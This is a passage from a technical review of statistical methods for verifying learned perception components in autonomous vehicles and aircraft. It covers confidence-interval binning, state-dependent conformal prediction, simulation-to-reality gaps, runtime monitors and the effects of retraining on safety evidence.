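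With 42 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, step 2 requires about 99.9% confidence for each bin. Narrower bins contain less data, so their confidence intervals are wider, but wider bins need more widening in step 3. A model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe run across all rates within the intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the true probability lies between these bounds with the chosen confidence, if the curve's change within each bin is at least as large as the real change. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave studying it theoretically to future work.

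The method was tested on emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a version of the YOLO11 detector and a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m produced 181,000 images with known distances. The complete braking system then ran 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s and crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence.

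The full method's intervals contained this range for every bin width, while those from a model that used plain measured rates never did. Without the widening in step 3, the method was right only for narrow bins. Cleaveland and colleagues also tried taking the rates and their confidence intervals directly from the fitted curve, but this failed for narrow bins.

A braking system that crashes two-thirds of the time is a good test of a model's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the method could establish a very low failure rate. The statistical analysis also treats the images as independent, although at these speeds a 5 m bin contains eight or nine consecutive images from each approach, or about 4,300 in all. If the images from one approach nearly always give the same result, they are equivalent to closer to 500 independent images, and the confidence interval should be about three times as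 wide. The extra width added to the interval to allow for changes within a bin may have hidden this problem here.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a detector's next error without assuming how its errors are distributed. Suppose engineers record the errors in 99 test cases. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error is at most 5%. In general, with N recorded errors, the (N + 1)(1 − α)-th smallest, rounding up, bounds the next error with probability at least 1 − α. The same rule gave the guaranteed thresholds for embeddings.

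The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent cases from the same conditions are exchangeable, but the frames of one drive aren't, because each depends on the one before. Engineers could calculate a separate bound for each time step and divide the allowed 5% among the steps. With 90 steps, each gets 0.056%, and a finite bound requires at least 1,799 recorded runs. Treating a whole run as one case and recording its largest error is usually better, because the bound then covers every frame of a new run at once.

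A single bound for the whole run can be very loose if the detector has trouble in only one place. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the system's possible states into regions and calculates a bound for each from the largest error that each run makes there. The allowed 5% chance of failure is split among the regions, so the chance that a run breaks any of the bounds is still at most 5%. A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries and each region's share of the 5%. It starts with 1,000 random candidates and runs for 100 generations, each time keeping the better half and replacing the rest with recombined or altered versions of those it kept.

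The bounds then go into a conventional safety proof. A verifier calculates every state the system could reach if its estimates were wrong by up to the bound for its current region. With probability at least 95%, a real run stays within the calculated states.

Geng and colleagues tried this on two systems and compared it with bounds that depend on time instead of place. One was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a neural network estimating its position from blurred images. The other was a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar, with an error that is largest near the corner. They collected 4,000 runs of each system, with 90 steps per run for the hill car and 50 for the racing car, and kept half for testing. Of the remaining runs, they used 500 for the hill car and 1,000 for the racing car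 to choose the regions, and the rest to set the bounds.

The table gives the version of each method with the smallest reachable sets.

| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Hill car: total width of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Hill car: test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Hill car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
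| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

Smaller reachable sets are better because they leave more room before the verifier can no longer rule out a crash. Dividing by region helped the hill car considerably, but took about five times as long to compute. It made little difference to the racing car. When the reachable states spread over several regions or steering commands, the verifier has to follow each case separately, which adds to the computing time. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases to reduce their number. For the racing car, a limit of 25 cases per step reduced the computing time to 49 hours, but also reduced the guaranteed distance from the walls to 9 cm.

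A 95% guarantee falls far short of what is required when failures can kill. Each racing-car run lasts five seconds, so an hour contains 720 of them, and up to 36 could break the bounds. Most of those may be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them. Engineers would quickly run out of data if they tried to make α much smaller than 5%, because with N recorded runs, the smallest α that gives a finite bound is 1/(N + 1). For less than one broken bound in a billion hours, they would need about 700 billion recorded runs.

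The 95% is also an average over all runs, so a detector can meet it and still break its bounds every time in a particular condition, such as darkness.

### From the simulator to the road

All these guarantees assume that operating conditions resemble test conditions. Li and colleagues state that their conformance figures apply only if states and lighting conditions in service follow the distribution from which they drew the samples. Mitra and colleagues set the same condition for the images used to compute a confusion matrix.

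If the probability of any event is at most η higher in operation than in testing, a failure rate of p in testing guarantees only a rate of at most p + η in operation. Suppose, for example, that one real situation in 1,000 is of a kind that the simulator never produces, such as a runway covered in wet leaves. The detector might fail in every such situation, so no amount of testing in this simulator can support a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the simulator would have to match reality to within one part in a billion, and nobody knows how to show that it does.

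Bensalem and colleagues, who describe a design method from the European research project FOCETA, point out that a photorealistic image isn't necessarily a real one. They want engineers to argue rigorously that the gap between synthetic and real data is closed. They still recommend simulation for finding dangerous situations cheaply and without risk to people, so that only the critical ones need repeating with real equipment. Engineers can often learn from a failure found in an imperfect simulator, but they can learn from a very low simulated failure rate only if the simulator is very good.

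Geng and colleagues tested a network on blurred images and called this a test of distribution shift, because the network had been trained on images without blur. But they set the error bounds using runs with the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that conformal bounds can correct for a difference between training and calibration, which is useful when developers can't retrain a network they have bought, but not that the bounds still hold if conditions change after calibration.

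### Checking whether the conditions still hold

If a guarantee covers only certain conditions, the system can check whether it is still in them. This is fairly easy when simple instruments can measure the conditions. Li and colleagues' proof for the landing system holds for particular combinations of ambient light and sun angle. The aircraft could use a light sensor, a clock and the runway's bearing to check whether the current combination is covered, and break off the landing if not. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis (2025)* considers more kinds of evidence, using a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities) to combine a hazard analysis with evidence about the training data, robustness and test coverage.

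Instruments can't help with conditions that nobody listed. For these, Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that learns from the network's past decisions. It records the network's internal features for each decision, groups similar ones together and draws a box around each group. A box is positive if the network's decisions there were good and negative if they were bad. The monitor accepts the network's answer for a new image if the features fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one.

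Engineers can then estimate how often the monitor is wrong within a box, and how often future images will fall in a known box. Bensalem and colleagues expect these estimates to combine into one guarantee for the network and monitor, but leave the derivation to future work. They also note that a monitor can make any network safe by rejecting every image, so a requirement on the monitor must also limit false alarms.

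A monitor reduces but does not eliminate the problem of unfamiliar conditions. If one situation in 1,000 is outside the domain and the monitor recognises 99% of these, the system continues without a warning in one situation in 100,000. Reducing that rate to 10⁻⁹ would require the monitor to miss no more than one unfamiliar situation in a million. Testing it to that standard would take about three million different unfamiliar situations, and if engineers could collect those, they could also train the detector on them.

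### Retraining

Developers continually improve detectors, often by retraining them with added images that a previous version got wrong. Retraining can change any of a network's weights, so it affects some kinds of evidence much more than others.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof about the network's outputs, such as local robustness | Void |
| Measured error rates, conformance and conformal bounds | Void until engineers measure them again |
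| Proof that the system is safe under a perception contract | Still valid if the rest of the system is unchanged |
| Proof of a guard that uses no learned components | Still valid |

Engineers can easily repeat a measurement that needs 34,500 simulated images, but they can't keep reusing the same test images. If they repeatedly choose the version that scores best on them, the score increasingly overstates performance. Conformal bounds may also stop holding when the controller changes, even if the detector doesn't. Geng and colleagues set their bounds from runs with a particular controller, and a new one takes the car to different places.

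Experience on the road is much harder to replace. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and receive a new detector every month. Each version accumulates 300,000 hours, which supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour if no failures occur. Ten million cars could collect the three billion hours needed for 10⁻⁹ in the same month, but by then people on the roads would have faced the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore list software updates among the changes that engineers must address before treating past performance as a guide to the future.

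Known faults are still worth repairing. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly increases long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running in the meantime. A retrained detector may well be safer than the one it replaces, but its developers have less evidence that it is.

### Which guarantees are achievable?

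Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a deterministic guarantee, which rules out failures altogether, is infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. They propose a statistical one instead:

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

This is an attractive target because engineers can calculate it from data and use the component's result in calculations for the whole system. It also allows for the detector sometimes being wrong. But δ covers only the chance that the sample was unrepresentative by chance. The formula is valid only if the sample came from the conditions the system will meet, so the wet leaves in the earlier example would not show up in either ε or δ.

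*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines the gaps that engineers would have to close before AI-based autonomous systems could match the integrity of conventional ones. It concludes that some "assurance uncertainty" is inevitable because the environment and the system are so complex. The term comes from earlier work by Burton and Herd, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains it as uncertainty about the confidence that a claim has been or will be satisfied. For example, a developer might report a miss rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence, and a reviewer could accept the arithmetic but still doubt that the test roads resemble the roads where the system will be used.

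Burton and colleagues recommend causal models of the environment and the system to reduce this doubt. In a model for the landing system, a low sun might cause glare, which hides the runway's key points and so causes wrong estimates. Engineers could then look for other causes of glare, such as a wet surface, and test them before an aircraft meets them. A causal model can also omit a cause, so the researchers want developers to keep reviewing the argument and to be open about how strong it is.

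The two positions are compatible, but Burton and colleagues' account fits better at the failure rates required for fatal accidents. At a failure rate of one in 100, the sampling error described by Bensalem and colleagues' formula may be the main uncertainty, and more data will reduce it. At one in a billion, even a very small mismatch between the tests and the real world matters more than sampling error.
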